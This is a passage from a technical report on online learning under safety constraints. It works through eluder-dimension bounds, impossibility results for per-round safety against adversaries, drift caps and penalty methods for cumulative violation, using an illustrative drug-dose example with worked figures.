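over the whole run, whatever actions and contexts occur. For a finite class, R is of the order of the logarithm of the number of rules, and for linear rules in d dimensions it is of order d log T. The readings can even be yes-or-no answers, such as whether the patient had a side effect, in which case logistic regression can serve as the oracle.

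The learner then forms the set F_t of all rules f whose squared differences from these predictions, (f(x_s, c_s) − ẑ_s)², sum to at most R over the past rounds. The oracle's guarantee implies that F_t contains the true rule in every round. The learner uses F_t and the current context to compute the optimistic and pessimistic sets as before.

Let R be 0.16, and suppose that the first 100 patients all weigh 80 kg. The multiples that pass the test then span a range of at most 2√(R/Σc_s²) = 0.1, say from 0.55 to 0.65. The next patient may have any weight (figures calculated here):

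| Weight of next patient | Pessimistic limit | True limit | Optimistic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| 80 kg | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 100 kg | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

If that patient weighs 50 kg, the limit falls from 0.48 to 0.30 in one round, and the learner has never treated anyone of this weight. It still has a safe dose close to the limit, because all 100 earlier measurements were of the same k.

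### From optimistic to pessimistic actions

An ordinary online learning algorithm recommends an action from the optimistic set, or a probability distribution over such actions. A mapping then turns the recommendation into one from the pessimistic set. With linear constraints, Sridharan and Yoo use the same scaling as OSOCO. In the dose example, the mapping only needs to cut the dose to the pessimistic limit.

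Any mapping into the pessimistic set is safe, but a poor one might keep returning to actions that reveal nothing. Sridharan and Yoo therefore weigh what the mapping costs against what the learner can find out. Let the spread at an action be the difference between the highest and lowest constraint values that the rules in F_t allow there. Their complexity measure for a round is

V_κ = (largest possible expected extra loss from the mapping) − κ × (expected spread at the action played).

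The number κ sets the rate at which loss is weighed against information. If V_κ is zero or negative, the learner gives up performance only where it is still uncertain about the constraint, so it also gains information when it does. In the dose example κ = 1 is enough, because cutting the dose from the optimistic to the pessimistic limit loses at most the width of the range for k times the patient's weight, which is the spread (worked out here).

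With probability at least 1 − 3p, every action is safe and the static regret is at most

Σ V_κ + κ(εT + 20·R·E(ε)/ε) + Q + √(2T log(1/p)),

for whichever κ and ε make the total smallest. The terms have different origins:

- Σ V_κ is the part of the cost of safety that the information gained does not cover. With a good mapping and a large enough κ, it is at most zero.
- The bracket bounds the total spread over the run. Rounds with a spread below ε add at most εT, and the eluder dimension E(ε) limits how many rounds can have a larger one.
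- Q is the regret of the inner algorithm on the optimistic sets. The benchmark action lies in all of these sets, so projecting onto a changing set never moves the learner away from it, and no term like S appears. For linear losses, gradient descent makes Q of order √T. For general losses, Sridharan and Yoo prove only that a suitable algorithm exists.
- The last term covers bad luck when the learner draws its actions at random.

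### What the eluder dimension counts

The eluder dimension measures how many times a class of rules can surprise the learner. In a sequence of action-context pairs, a pair is a surprise at scale ε if two rules in the class nearly agree on all earlier pairs (their squared differences sum to at most ε²) but differ by more than ε on this one. The eluder dimension E(ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is a surprise at one common scale larger than ε. It is at most N − 1 for a finite class of N rules and of order d log(1/ε) for linear rules in d dimensions.

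For the weight-based limit, the eluder dimension at small scales is 4, which can be worked out by hand. The predictions of two candidate multiples differ in proportion to the patient's weight, so a new patient is a surprise only if the square of their weight exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier weights. Patients of 40, 41, 58 and 82 kg, in that order, satisfy this. A fifth would have to weigh more than 115 kg, which is outside the range, and no other choice of weights gives a longer sequence.

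If each weight class instead had its own limit, unrelated to the others, the learner could not use patients from other classes to predict the limit for the first patient in a new class. The eluder dimension would then equal the number of classes, and an adversary could keep sending patients from new classes.

When E(ε) is small, choosing ε of order 1/√T makes the bracket of order √T. In the dose example, if every patient weighs 80 kg, the spread is about 0.8/√t after t patients. Adding this up over 10,000 patients gives a loss from safety of at most about 160. Staying at the dose that is safe for the smallest possible k would give a loss of 3,200 (calculated here).

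The benchmark is the best fixed action that is safe in every round. If an action is a dose, the benchmark is a dose of 0.24 for everyone, the limit for the lightest possible patient, and a learner that adjusts to weight can easily beat it. The benchmark is more useful if the action is a dose per kilogram. The best fixed action is then the true multiple, and the limit on the action no longer depends on weight. Sridharan and Yoo allow arbitrary action sets, so their theorem also covers this version.

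They construct mappings with a bounded κ for finite action sets, linear constraints and a generalisation of linear constraints. The theorem allows contexts, but none of these cases includes them, so anyone who wants to use the result with contexts has to find a suitable mapping for their problem.

### When safe learning is impossible

A low eluder dimension and good oracles do not guarantee that the learner can move beyond the actions it already knows are safe. Sridharan and Yoo give the example of a linear constraint f·x ≤ 0, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1 and the learner knows only that the action 0 is safe. The pessimistic set contains only 0, where readings are pure noise, so the learner can never try another action.

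Their lower bound generalises this example. It assumes a fixed loss, no contexts and a class with finite eluder dimension. It even lets the learner know the loss of the best safe action. Suppose that for some κ the average of V_κ stays above some h > 0 in the long run, whatever mapping the learner uses. Then a set of safe actions exists with two properties:

- Every action in it is worse than the best safe action by at least h.
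- Even a learner that knew the exact constraint value at every action in the set could not prove any action outside it safe.

A learner that starts with this set can't leave it without risking a breach, so its regret is at least hT. Suppose a doctor has two drugs and knows safe doses of only the first. If the doctor can't learn anything about the second drug's safety from the first, and the second would lower the loss by 0.3 per patient, the regret over T patients is at least 0.3T.

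The result is asymptotic. It separates problems where sublinear regret is possible from those where it is not, but gives no rate for a finite number of rounds.

If the learner only has to keep the total violation small, it needs none of this and can play the optimistic actions without a mapping. Sridharan and Yoo bound the sum of the constraint values by the same bracket as above. Their proof bounds each breach by the spread at the action played, so the result also holds for the sum of positive parts, where slack in one round cannot offset a breach in another.

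### The initial actions must be safe in every context

The adversary may pick any context first, so the initial safe doses in the example are those up to 0.08, which are safe for a 40 kg patient even if k is only 0.2.

How much this limits the learner depends on the class of rules. Since 0.08 is known to be safe for the lightest patient, k must be at least 0.2, so a 100 kg patient can receive 0.2 in the first round, and the learner soon does much better. If the limits for each weight class are unrelated, the learner can't infer one from another, and the first patient in every class can receive no more than 0.08.

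Sometimes no such action exists, as when a drug works only near a target level that varies widely from patient to patient. Safe-OGD would still work here because it receives each patient's full safe range. A learner that receives only the context has no first action that is guaranteed to be safe, unless it can define its actions relative to the context, for example as a dose per kilogram.

Work on contextual bandits, where the learner observes only the reward of the action it took, relies on similar assumptions. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, let the set of available actions change every round while the cost rule stays fixed and linear. They require one known safe action to be available in every round. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) also assumes a baseline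 action with a known cost. As with S-OPS, the constraint covers only the expected cost of a randomised decision, here given the current context.

### If the rule itself changes

If the multiple k drops from 0.6 to 0.4 after the first 100 patients, and everyone still weighs 80 kg, the limit falls from 0.48 to 0.32. The context doesn't show this change. The learner's range for k is still 0.55 to 0.65, so it gives a dose of 0.44 and exceeds the limit by 0.12.

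The claim that the true rule always belongs to F_t fails. The oracle's guarantee assumes that a single f* generates all the readings, and after the drop no such rule exists. The pessimistic set is then safe for a rule that no longer applies. The learner cannot readmit the correct rule later, because each candidate's sum of squared differences can only grow, and the multiple 0.4 already failed the test after the first seven patients.

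If the oracle predicts from the average of all past measurements, the next 97 patients each receive at least 0.12 too much. After that, no multiple passes the test, so F_t is empty, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do in that case. If the oracle instead switched to the new multiple at once, F_t would be empty after seven patients, but all seven would still receive too much. These figures are this report's own calculations, which average out the noise and assume the learner always gives the highest dose it considers safe.

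Whether the context or the rule is changing is partly a matter of description. The learner knows the number of the round, so it could treat that number as part of the context, and any changing rule then becomes a fixed function of patient and time. This helps if the learner knows the form of the change. If the multiple follows a straight line over time, the rule has two unknown parameters, and the same algorithm can learn them. But if the multiple may take any value in any round, the eluder dimension is T and the regret bound exceeds T (worked out here). The learner then can't infer anything about the current limit from past measurements, and it can safely give only the doses it knew to be safe at the start.

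## Constraints chosen after the action: what no algorithm can guarantee

If an adversary can set each constraint freely and the learner sees it only after acting, the learner can stay safe only by choosing actions that every possible constraint allows. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The derivations in this section were done for this report, except where a paper is named.

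### A proof in the dose example

Suppose the limit b_t can take any value between 0.2 and 1 in each round. The learner is given this range, so it can always safely choose a dose up to 0.2. It sees each limit exactly, but only after giving the dose. The loss is again 1 − x. The learner may randomise, and it guarantees that on every possible sequence of limits, the probability of any unsafe dose in the whole run is at most p.

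Consider the harmless sequence, in which the limit is 1 in every round, and pick any round s.

1. Compare the harmless sequence with one in which the limit is 0.2 in round s and 1 in all other rounds.
2. The two sequences are identical before round s. The learner has seen the same limits and losses in both, so it chooses x_s with the same probabilities.
3. On the sequence with the low limit, every dose above 0.2 in round s is unsafe, so the learner gives such a dose with probability at most p.
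4. It therefore also gives a dose above 0.2 with probability at most p in round s of the harmless sequence, where such a dose would have been safe.

This holds for every round s. Since no dose exceeds 1, the expected dose in each round is at most 0.2(1 − p) + p, and the expected loss is at least 0.8(1 − p). The best dose on the harmless sequence is 1, which has no loss at all. Hence

expected regret ≥ 0.8(1 − p)T,

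which is 792 for T = 1,000 and p = 0.01. A learner that gives 0.2 in every round has a regret of 800, so accepting a one per cent risk saves only 8.

The bound cannot be improved. A learner can toss a weighted coin once, before the first round, and then give the same value in every round: 1 with probability p, and 0.2 otherwise. It meets its safety guarantee on every sequence, and its expected regret on the harmless sequence is exactly 0.8(1 − p)T.

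The learner's regret is also high in most runs, not only on average. The expected number of rounds with a dose above 0.2 is at most pT, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the learner gives such doses in at least half of the rounds is at most 2p. With p = 0.01, its regret over 1,000 rounds is above 400 with probability at least 98 per cent.

The adversary needs very little power for this. It can fix all the limits in advance, without seeing any dose, and at most one of them has to differ from 1. The result holds even if the learner is told that there will be at most one bad round, because the proof uses only such sequences.

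### Randomising, full information and a fixed benchmark

Randomising among doses above 0.2 doesn't lower the risk, because a single limit of 0.2 makes all of them unsafe at once. Randomising can help when each constraint rules out only a few actions. Suppose a doctor has 1,000 equally good drugs and the adversary makes one of them harmful in each round. A drug picked at random then has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. Even so, the chance of at least one harmful choice in 1,000 rounds is about 63 per cent, and reducing it to one per cent would require about 100,000 drugs.

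Requiring safety only in expectation does not make low regret easier to achieve. If the expected dose must stay within the limit in every round, the same comparison shows that the expected dose is at most 0.2 on the harmless sequence, so the regret is at least 800, slightly more than before.

The learner in the proof sees every past limit without noise, and it could also know all the losses in advance. It knows a Slater gap too, here 0.2 at the dose 0. It still cannot guarantee safety, only because it does not know the current limit when it acts.

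Static regret equals dynamic regret on the harmless sequence, since the best dose there is 1 in every round. If the bad round does occur, the best fixed dose that is safe in every round is 0.2, so a learner that always gives 0.2 has zero static regret. Its static regret is large only when the drop it guards against never happens.

A learner can do much better if it may occasionally break the constraint. Suppose it starts with a dose of 1 and afterwards always gives the lowest limit it has seen so far. Whenever it exceeds a limit, its next dose is lower by the excess, so the excesses add up to at most 0.8, however long the run. Its dose is never below the best fixed safe dose, so its static regret is never positive. But one patient may receive the whole excess of 0.8, making that patient's dose five times the safe dose.

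### Published impossibility results

The claim that per-round safety is impossible against an adversary appears in the literature without a proof. In *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016) study a learner that sees a context, then chooses among several options, each with a cost and a risk. Ideally, the learner would keep the expected risk below a threshold in every round. They remark that satisfying an adversarial constraint exactly in every round is impossible, and they bound the total instead. They assume no rule that ties the risks to the context, so seeing the context doesn't help.

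Taken literally, the remark is too strong for the dose example, where a learner that always gives 0.2 satisfies every constraint. It is correct when no action is safe under every constraint the adversary may choose. For example, suppose the drug works only within 0.1 of a target, which is either 0.2 or 0.8. However the learner chooses its first dose, for at least one of these targets the dose will miss with probability at least one half. This is true even if the target never moves afterwards, so that some fixed dose would have been safe in every round. Sun and colleagues assume that such a fixed choice exists, but the learner can identify it only in hindsight.

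The learner therefore cannot guarantee safety unless some action is always safe. If such an action exists, the learner can guarantee safety, but it cannot also guarantee sublinear regret unless the always-safe actions are nearly as good as the benchmark. Sun and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, adapted from Mannor and colleagues, for constraints that need to hold only on average.

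The closest published theorem on safety in every round is Sridharan and Yoo's lower bound of hT for a fixed constraint, where h is the loss from being confined to provably safe actions. The dose example gives a bound of the same form, with h = 0.8, but their theorem doesn't cover it. Their learner is stuck because no safe action gives it the measurement it needs, whereas the learner in the dose example receives the complete constraint after every round but can't rely on it applying in the next.

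Other lower bounds for adversarial constraints concern cumulative violation. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) analyses a method that takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point satisfying all constraints seen so far. In one dimension, its total violation stays below a constant on simple problems, much like that of the learner that gives the lowest limit so far. In d ≥ 2 dimensions, the paper constructs a problem where the total is at least of order T^{(d−1)/(2d)}, even though some fixed action satisfies every constraint.

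The adversary starts with a ball and repeatedly cuts off a thin cap at the algorithm's current point. The losses then move the algorithm to another point on the edge, where the adversary makes the next cut. After going around one layer of the ball, the adversary repeats the procedure on a slightly smaller ball. In two dimensions with 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this gives about 1,000 violations of about 0.01 each, or about 10 in total. The construction is tailored to one algorithm, so it doesn't show that every algorithm must accumulate this much violation.

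### A known budget for the total change

The proof relied on a limit that could fall from 1 to 0.2 in one round, so an obvious remedy is to restrict how much the limit can move. Suppose the learner knows that the limit was 0.6 just before the first round and that its total movement over the run, V_g, is at most 0.2.

If the limit stays at 0.6, the budget is never used, but a learner that must be safe with certainty can still never give more than 0.4. It loses 0.2 per round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds. Allowing a one per cent probability of failure reduces the total loss only to 194 at best.

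The learner's position improves when the limit moves, because movement in either direction uses up the budget. Its highest safe dose is the last limit minus the remaining budget:

| Movement so far | Last limit | Budget left | Highest safe dose | Loss per round if the limit now stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fell by 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fell by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
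| Rose by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Rose by 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

(The last column compares the dose with the current limit.)

If the limit falls, the safe dose stays the same because the learner had already allowed for the fall. When the limit rises, the safe dose rises by twice as much. The learner loses the most when the limit never changes.

In general, with a budget V_g, regret is at least V_g × T when the limit stays still, provided that the limit starts at least V_g above the doses that are always safe. Regret can therefore be sublinear only if the budget shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This is far stricter than Besbes and colleagues' condition for changing losses, where the budget only has to grow more slowly than T. The condition is stricter because the learner has to prepare for a change in the constraint in every round, whereas it can adjust to a change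 in the losses after it happens.

### A known cap on each change

With a drift cap, the learner has to prepare only for one small step. Suppose the limit again starts at 0.6, with δ = 0.0002, and the learner gives the last limit minus 0.0002, as in the earlier example of a sliding limit. If the limit stays at 0.6, the learner loses 0.0002 per round, or 0.2 over 1,000 rounds. Over those rounds, the cap permits the same total change as the budget above, 0.2, but the loss is a thousand times smaller.

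No learner that is certainly safe can do better. Whatever has happened so far, the next limit may be δ lower than the last one, so the dose may never exceed b_{t−1} − δ. (This assumes that the last limit is at least δ above 0.2.) If the limit never moves, every dose is at least δ below it, and therefore

regret ≥ δT.

The rule "last limit minus δ" attains this bound. On other paths, its dynamic regret is δT plus the net rise of the limit over the run, because the intermediate limits cancel in the sum. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret is 0.2 if the limit stays at 0.6. If the limit falls by the full 0.0002 in every round, the regret is zero, because the margin δ equals the drop each time. If the limit rises by that amount in every round, the regret is 0.4.

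A small failure probability p hardly changes the lower bound. If the limit stays at 1, the highest possible dose, but could fall to 1 − δ in any single round, then by the earlier argument the learner exceeds 1 − δ with probability at most p in each round. Its expected regret is therefore at least δ(1 − p)T. Static regret is again the same, because its benchmark is also a dose of 1 in every round.

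A fixed cap therefore still leads to linear regret, though with a small slope. For regret of order √T, the cap has to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. With 10,000 rounds, a cap of 0.01 forces a regret of 100. In the example behind the lower bound, the constraint doesn't move at all, and all the regret comes from possible movement that the learner cannot rule out. Hamoud and colleagues instead explain the need for a shrinking cap by the constraint's total movement, which they set equal to δT, the most that the cap permits.

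The cap applies to the value of the constraint, so the steepness of the constraint matters too. In the dose example, a change of δ in the value moves the limit by δ. If the value instead rises in a straight line from −0.1 at a dose of 0 to zero at a dose of 1, a change of 0.0002 can lower the limit from 1 to 0.998, and the minimum regret over 1,000 rounds is 2 instead of 0.2. For a straight-line constraint with slack G at a dose of 0 and none at a dose of 1, the lower bound is δT/G. A small Slater gap raises the minimum regret because a slight change in a shallow constraint can rule out many actions.

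### An unknown cap

All this assumes that the learner knows δ. Suppose instead that it knows only that some cap exists, and has to be safe whatever the cap is. A limit that has stayed at 1 for 500 rounds is consistent with a cap of zero, but equally with a cap of 0.8 that the adversary hasn't yet used, so the limit may still fall to 0.2 in the next round. The first proof therefore applies unchanged, and the expected regret on the harmless sequence is again at least 0.8(1 − p)T.

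Estimating the cap on per-round changes from past changes doesn't solve the problem. For example, if the limit falls by 0.0002 per round for 500 rounds, from 0.6 to 0.5, a cautious learner might set its margin at ten times the largest fall so far and choose 0.498. If the limit then drops to 0.3, the learner exceeds it by almost 0.2. A larger multiple would fail against a larger drop.

Even if the changes were random, it would be hard to learn a safe margin from past falls. Suppose a run contains 1,000 small falls of different sizes, in random order, with the limit near 0.6. The learner gives 0.2 for the first m rounds while it watches, then gives the last limit minus the largest fall so far. It stays safe for the rest of the run only if the largest fall of all is among the first m, which has probability m/1,000. To be 99 per cent certain of safety, the learner would have to watch for 990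 rounds. Without further assumptions about the sizes of the falls, it would gain almost nothing over giving 0.2 throughout.

The cap therefore has to come from knowledge about the problem, such as how fast a vehicle can move or how quickly a patient's tolerance can change. Before choosing each action, both algorithms that Hamoud and colleagues propose add δ to the last observed constraint. Hamoud and colleagues list lower bounds for this setting as a direction for future research, so their paper contains no counterpart to the derivations above.

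Assuming too high a cap increases the learner's loss, while assuming too low a cap can make its doses unsafe. If the true cap is 0.0002 and the limit stays still, a learner that assumes 0.002 loses 2 over 1,000 rounds instead of 0.2. If it assumes 0.0002 but the limit falls by 0.001 per round, then as the limit falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the learner gives 400 unsafe doses in a row, each only 0.0008 too high.

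A learner with a forecast of the next limit can be safe if it knows the largest possible forecast error and stays that far below the forecast. A drift cap is a special case in which the forecast is the last limit and the largest error is δ. Without a known bound on the error, forecasts can reduce the total violation but can't guarantee safety in every round. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) assumes no such bound and limits the cumulative violation to the order of the square root of the total forecast error, up to logarithmic factors. If the forecasts are perfect except in one round, this total is small, but the dose in that round may still be far above the limit.

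## Average constraint satisfaction against an adversary

An unrestricted adversary makes safety in every round incompatible with low regret, so most work on adversarial constraints only bounds some measure of total violation. Mannor and colleagues proved that, in general, a learner cannot even satisfy the constraint on average while matching the best fixed action that also satisfies it on average. This is impossible even though averaging lets slack in one round fully offset a breach in another.

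### A game with two doses and two kinds of day

Mannor and colleagues prove it with a game in which each side has two options. The payoffs below are theirs, with medical labels added. In each round, the learner picks a dose and the adversary picks the kind of day, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The long-run average cost must not exceed 0.

| | Good day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost +1 |
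| Low dose | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

The full dose always gives a higher reward, but on bad days it uses up slack. Let q be the share of bad days. A fixed mixture that gives the full dose with probability α has an average cost of 2αq − 1. If at most half the days are bad, the learner could have given the full dose every day, for an average reward of 1. If more than half are bad, the best α is 1/(2q) and the average reward is 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q, which falls to 0 when every day is bad.

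A short version of the argument shows the learner's dilemma (figures calculated here):

1. The first 1,000 days are all bad. The learner gives the full dose on a share a of them, where a is at least 1/2, so its total cost is 1,000(2a − 1).
2. If the constraint has to hold on average at this point, a can be at most 1/2.
3. The next 1,000 days are all good. Half of all days are now bad, so the full dose on every day would have had a total cost of 0 and a reward of 2,000.
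4. The learner earned 1,000(2a − 1) on the bad days and can earn at most 1,000 on the good ones, which makes 2,000a in total. It falls short of the benchmark by at least 2,000(1 − a).

The excess cost after 1,000 days and the shortfall after 2,000 days add up to at least 1,000, whatever a is. A cautious learner with a = 1/2 has no excess cost but misses half of the benchmark's reward. A learner with a = 1 can match the benchmark, but only after incurring an excess cost of 1,000.

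One such episode would not matter in a very long run, so the adversary has to repeat it. In the proof by Mannor and colleagues, the adversary picks bad days until the learner's overall share of full doses is at most 3/4, then picks good days for the same number of rounds, and starts again. If the share stays above 3/4, the bad days continue and the average cost stays near or above 1/2. Otherwise, half of the days are bad at the end of each cycle, so the benchmark's average reward is 1. By then the learner has given the low dose in at least an eighth of all rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8.

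Knowing the length of the run does not help the learner (worked out here). Suppose it knows that there will be 2,000 days and the first 1,000 are bad. It has to give the full dose on nearly all of those 1,000 days in case the rest are good. But if fair coin tosses decide whether each remaining day is good or bad, it can bring its total cost back to 0 only by giving the low dose from then on. It then earns about 500, while the best fixed mixture earns about 833.

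### What the learner can attain

The best average reward in hindsight is a function of q. Mannor and colleagues show that the learner can always attain the largest convex function that never exceeds it, while satisfying the constraint on average. With a single constraint, no learner can guarantee more. In the game, this convex function is 1 − q, the share of good days. When half the days are bad, the learner can therefore guarantee an average reward of 1/2, while the benchmark earns 1.

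Convexity matters because the adversary can produce the same share of bad days by mixing them evenly with good days or by running a long bad phase followed by a long good one. In the second case, the learner has to satisfy the constraint by the end of the bad phase, so it earns only the average of what it could earn in each phase. This difficulty arises because the adversary affects the constraint. If the constraint depended only on the dose, the benchmark would already be convex and the learner could match it.

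The learner can attain the lower target by forecasting the adversary's choices. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of being bad turn out bad. The learner then plays the best mixture that would satisfy the constraint if the forecast were correct. In 2009, Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way to produce such forecasts, so they tested simpler heuristics on a controller that puts a computer's processor to sleep to save power. The constraint limits the average penalty for delaying the user, and fewer delays later can reasonably make up for a short delay now.

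### Comparing only with actions that are feasible in every round

Most later work on adversarial constraints keeps ordinary regret but uses a weaker benchmark, a fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. In the game, a mixture that gives the full dose with probability 1/2 has an expected cost of 0 on a bad day, and any higher probability breaks the constraint. Over 1,000 bad and 1,000 good days, the benchmarks are as follows (calculated here):

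| Standard | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Best fixed mixture that satisfies the constraint on average | 2,000 |
| Highest reward that a learner can guarantee | 1,000 |
| Best fixed mixture that satisfies the constraint every day | 500 |

*A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) criticises the every-round benchmark as very restrictive because it excludes strategies that balance their budget over a longer period. Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues had already proposed a compromise in *Cautious regret minimization* (2019), a benchmark that must satisfy the constraint over every window of K consecutive rounds. If good and bad days alternate, giving the full dose every day qualifies with K = 2. If 1,000 bad days come first, it qualifies only if K is about as long as the whole run.

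With the every-round benchmark, a simple penalty method achieves low regret and low total violation at the same time. Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, have the learner do the following after each round:

1. It adds the positive part of g_t(x_t) to a running total Q, so slack in one round cannot offset a breach in another.
2. It forms a combined loss, f_t(x) plus a weight times the positive part of g_t(x). The weight grows exponentially with Q.
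3. It takes a gradient step on the combined loss and moves to the nearest point of the known action set.

The benchmark never breaks a constraint, so its penalty is zero in every round. An action that satisfies the constraint only on average would incur penalties in some rounds, and the argument would fail.

After rescaling the losses and constraints, Sinha and Vaze set the weight to λe^{λQ} with λ = 1/(2√T). The usual regret guarantee for gradient descent on the combined losses then leads to

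½e^{λQ} + R ≤ 1 + √T,

where R is the regret at the end of the run. Since the first term is positive, R is at most 1 + √T. The regret also can't be lower than −T/2, because the rescaled losses differ by at most 1/2 per round. That limits the exponential to order T, so Q is at most of order √T log T.

In the original units, the regret is at most 2GD(√T + 1) and the total violation at most 4GD√T ln(2 + 4T). D is the diameter of the action set, and G, in these two formulas only, is the steepest slope of any loss or constraint, not the Slater gap. Both D and G are 1 in the dose example, so over a million rounds the regret is at most about 2,000 and the total excess dose at most about 60,800. Below about 1,100 rounds, the violation bound is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible total (figures calculated here).

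### Keeping every past constraint

The lower bound on violation that applies to every algorithm is only of order √d in d dimensions, so Sinha and Vaze's bounds, which they describe as optimal up to a logarithm, left room for improvement in a fixed dimension. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, showed that in two dimensions a learner can have regret of order √T with a total violation of at most 4GD·T^{1/3}, again without offsetting. For a million rounds with G = D = 1, the bound on violation is 400 instead of 60,800.

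The algorithm, which Vaze and Sinha introduced in 2025, is the one from the previous section that moves to the nearest point satisfying all past constraints. The proof is geometric. The set of actions that satisfy all constraints so far can only shrink. Suppose a new constraint excludes the learner's current action, and the learner has to move a distance p to get back into the set. Draw a line through the new point, at right angles to the move, and let w be the length of this line inside the old set. Everything on the learner's side of the line is lost, so

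- the area falls by at least pw/2;
- the perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

A cut removes a lot of area if it is wide and a lot of perimeter if it is narrow. The initial area and perimeter are limited, so the learner cannot be forced to make large moves too often. If w is at least p, the product of the two losses is at least a constant times p³. Hölder's inequality then bounds the sum of all such moves by a constant times the cube root of area × perimeter × T, which explains the exponent of 1/3. If w is smaller than p, the perimeter alone falls by at least 0.6p, so these moves add only a constant to the total (the last three sentences are this report's own derivation).

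In March 2026, Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the total violation of this algorithm in two dimensions is bounded by a constant. Their July lower bound, of order T^{(d−1)/(2d)} in d dimensions, rules this out because it grows as T^{1/4} when d = 2. They also report a result by Sarkar and Sinha that the violation is at most of order √T in any dimension. The exponent of the lower bound approaches 1/2 as d grows, so the two bounds nearly match in high dimensions. Another algorithm might still have a smaller violation.

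Accepting more regret can also reduce violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) proposes a method with a parameter β that controls this tradeoff. In the table, "violation" is the sum of positive parts, and the orders omit logarithms and problem-dependent constants.

| Method | Regret | Highest total violation |
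|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | √T | At most √T |
| Keeping every constraint, one dimension | √T | Constant |
| Keeping every constraint, two dimensions | √T | Between T^{1/4} and T^{1/3} |
| Keeping every constraint, d dimensions | √T | Between T^{(d−1)/(2d)} and √T |
| Adjustable trade-off, β from 1/2 to 1 | T^β | At most T^{1−β} |

With β = 3/4, a million rounds give a regret of about 32,000 and a violation of about 32. However, each round takes on the order of T^d steps, which is 10^{12} in two dimensions.

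A learner that keeps every constraint loses performance that static regret doesn't measure. If the dose limit is 0.2 on the first day and 1 on all later days, the learner gives at most 0.2 for the rest of the run. The benchmark also has to stay at 0.2, so static regret remains small, but dynamic regret grows by at least 0.8 per round.

### Bounds without a Slater gap

Many penalty methods rely on a Slater gap, which exists when some action has slack in every round. The penalty weight rises after breaches, and the learner can lower it by playing that action. If the slack is small, the weight falls slowly and more violation accumulates. Yu and colleagues remove the dependence on slack by subtracting a correction R_t in each round, so the running total changes by g_t(x_t) − R_t. The correction keeps the total from growing too large even when no action has any slack.

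For constraints drawn independently from one distribution, Yu and colleagues prove an expected regret of order √T, compared with the best fixed action that is feasible in expectation, and an expected total violation of order √T log T. They also prove high-probability versions of both bounds. In this total, slack in some rounds can offset breaches in others. With T at a million rounds and a Slater gap G of 0.001, the earlier bound of order √T/G is a million, so it is uninformative, while √T log T is about 14,000 (calculated here, without constants).

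For adversarial constraints, Yu and colleagues return to the every-round benchmark and to the sum of positive parts. Their rates in this setting match those of Sinha and Vaze, who already needed no Slater gap. Yu and colleagues add an algorithm that does not need to know T and still achieves regret of order log T when the losses are strongly convex, that is, curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

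### What a cumulative bound permits

Suppose a method guarantees a total violation of at most 1,000 over a million rounds, which is √T with a constant of one. Even if rounds under the limit cannot offset rounds over it, up to 10,000 rounds can each exceed the limit by 0.1, and we cannot tell from the bound which ones. A learner that only chooses actions satisfying every past constraint may go 999,999 rounds without a breach and then meet a constraint that excludes its current action.

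### Accepting a fixed fraction of the best reward

The alternative is to keep the stronger benchmark, the best fixed mixture that satisfies the constraint only on average, and accept a fraction of its reward. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) shows that a learner can earn at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of that reward, up to an error that grows more slowly than T, while its total violation also grows more slowly than T.

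The fraction has a simple explanation if ρ is a Slater gap (derived here). The explanation assumes that rewards are never negative, constraint values never exceed 1, and some fixed mixture of actions has expected slack of at least ρ in every round. A strategy can then follow the benchmark with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and this mixture otherwise. In any round, the benchmark adds at most ρ/(1 + ρ) to the strategy's expected constraint value, and the mixture subtracts at least as much. The strategy is therefore feasible in every round and earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward.

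A learner that has small regret against every mixture that is feasible in every round therefore earns this fraction. In the game, the low dose has slack 1 every day, so the fraction is 1/2. Adding 1 to each reward makes all rewards non-negative. Over 1,000 bad and 1,000 good days, the benchmark then earns 4,000. Half of that is 2,000, and the mixture that picks each dose with equal probability earns 2,500.

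The guarantee is weak when the slack is small. With ρ = 0.1 the learner is guaranteed only 9 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and with ρ = 0.01 only 1 per cent. The shortfall also grows in proportion to T, so a longer run doesn't bring the learner closer to the benchmark.

### A variation budget does not help with a shared stock

In the game with 1,000 bad days followed by 1,000 good ones, the learner can't match the average benchmark even though conditions change only once. So when the constraint links the rounds, limiting the total change is not enough to make the benchmark achievable.

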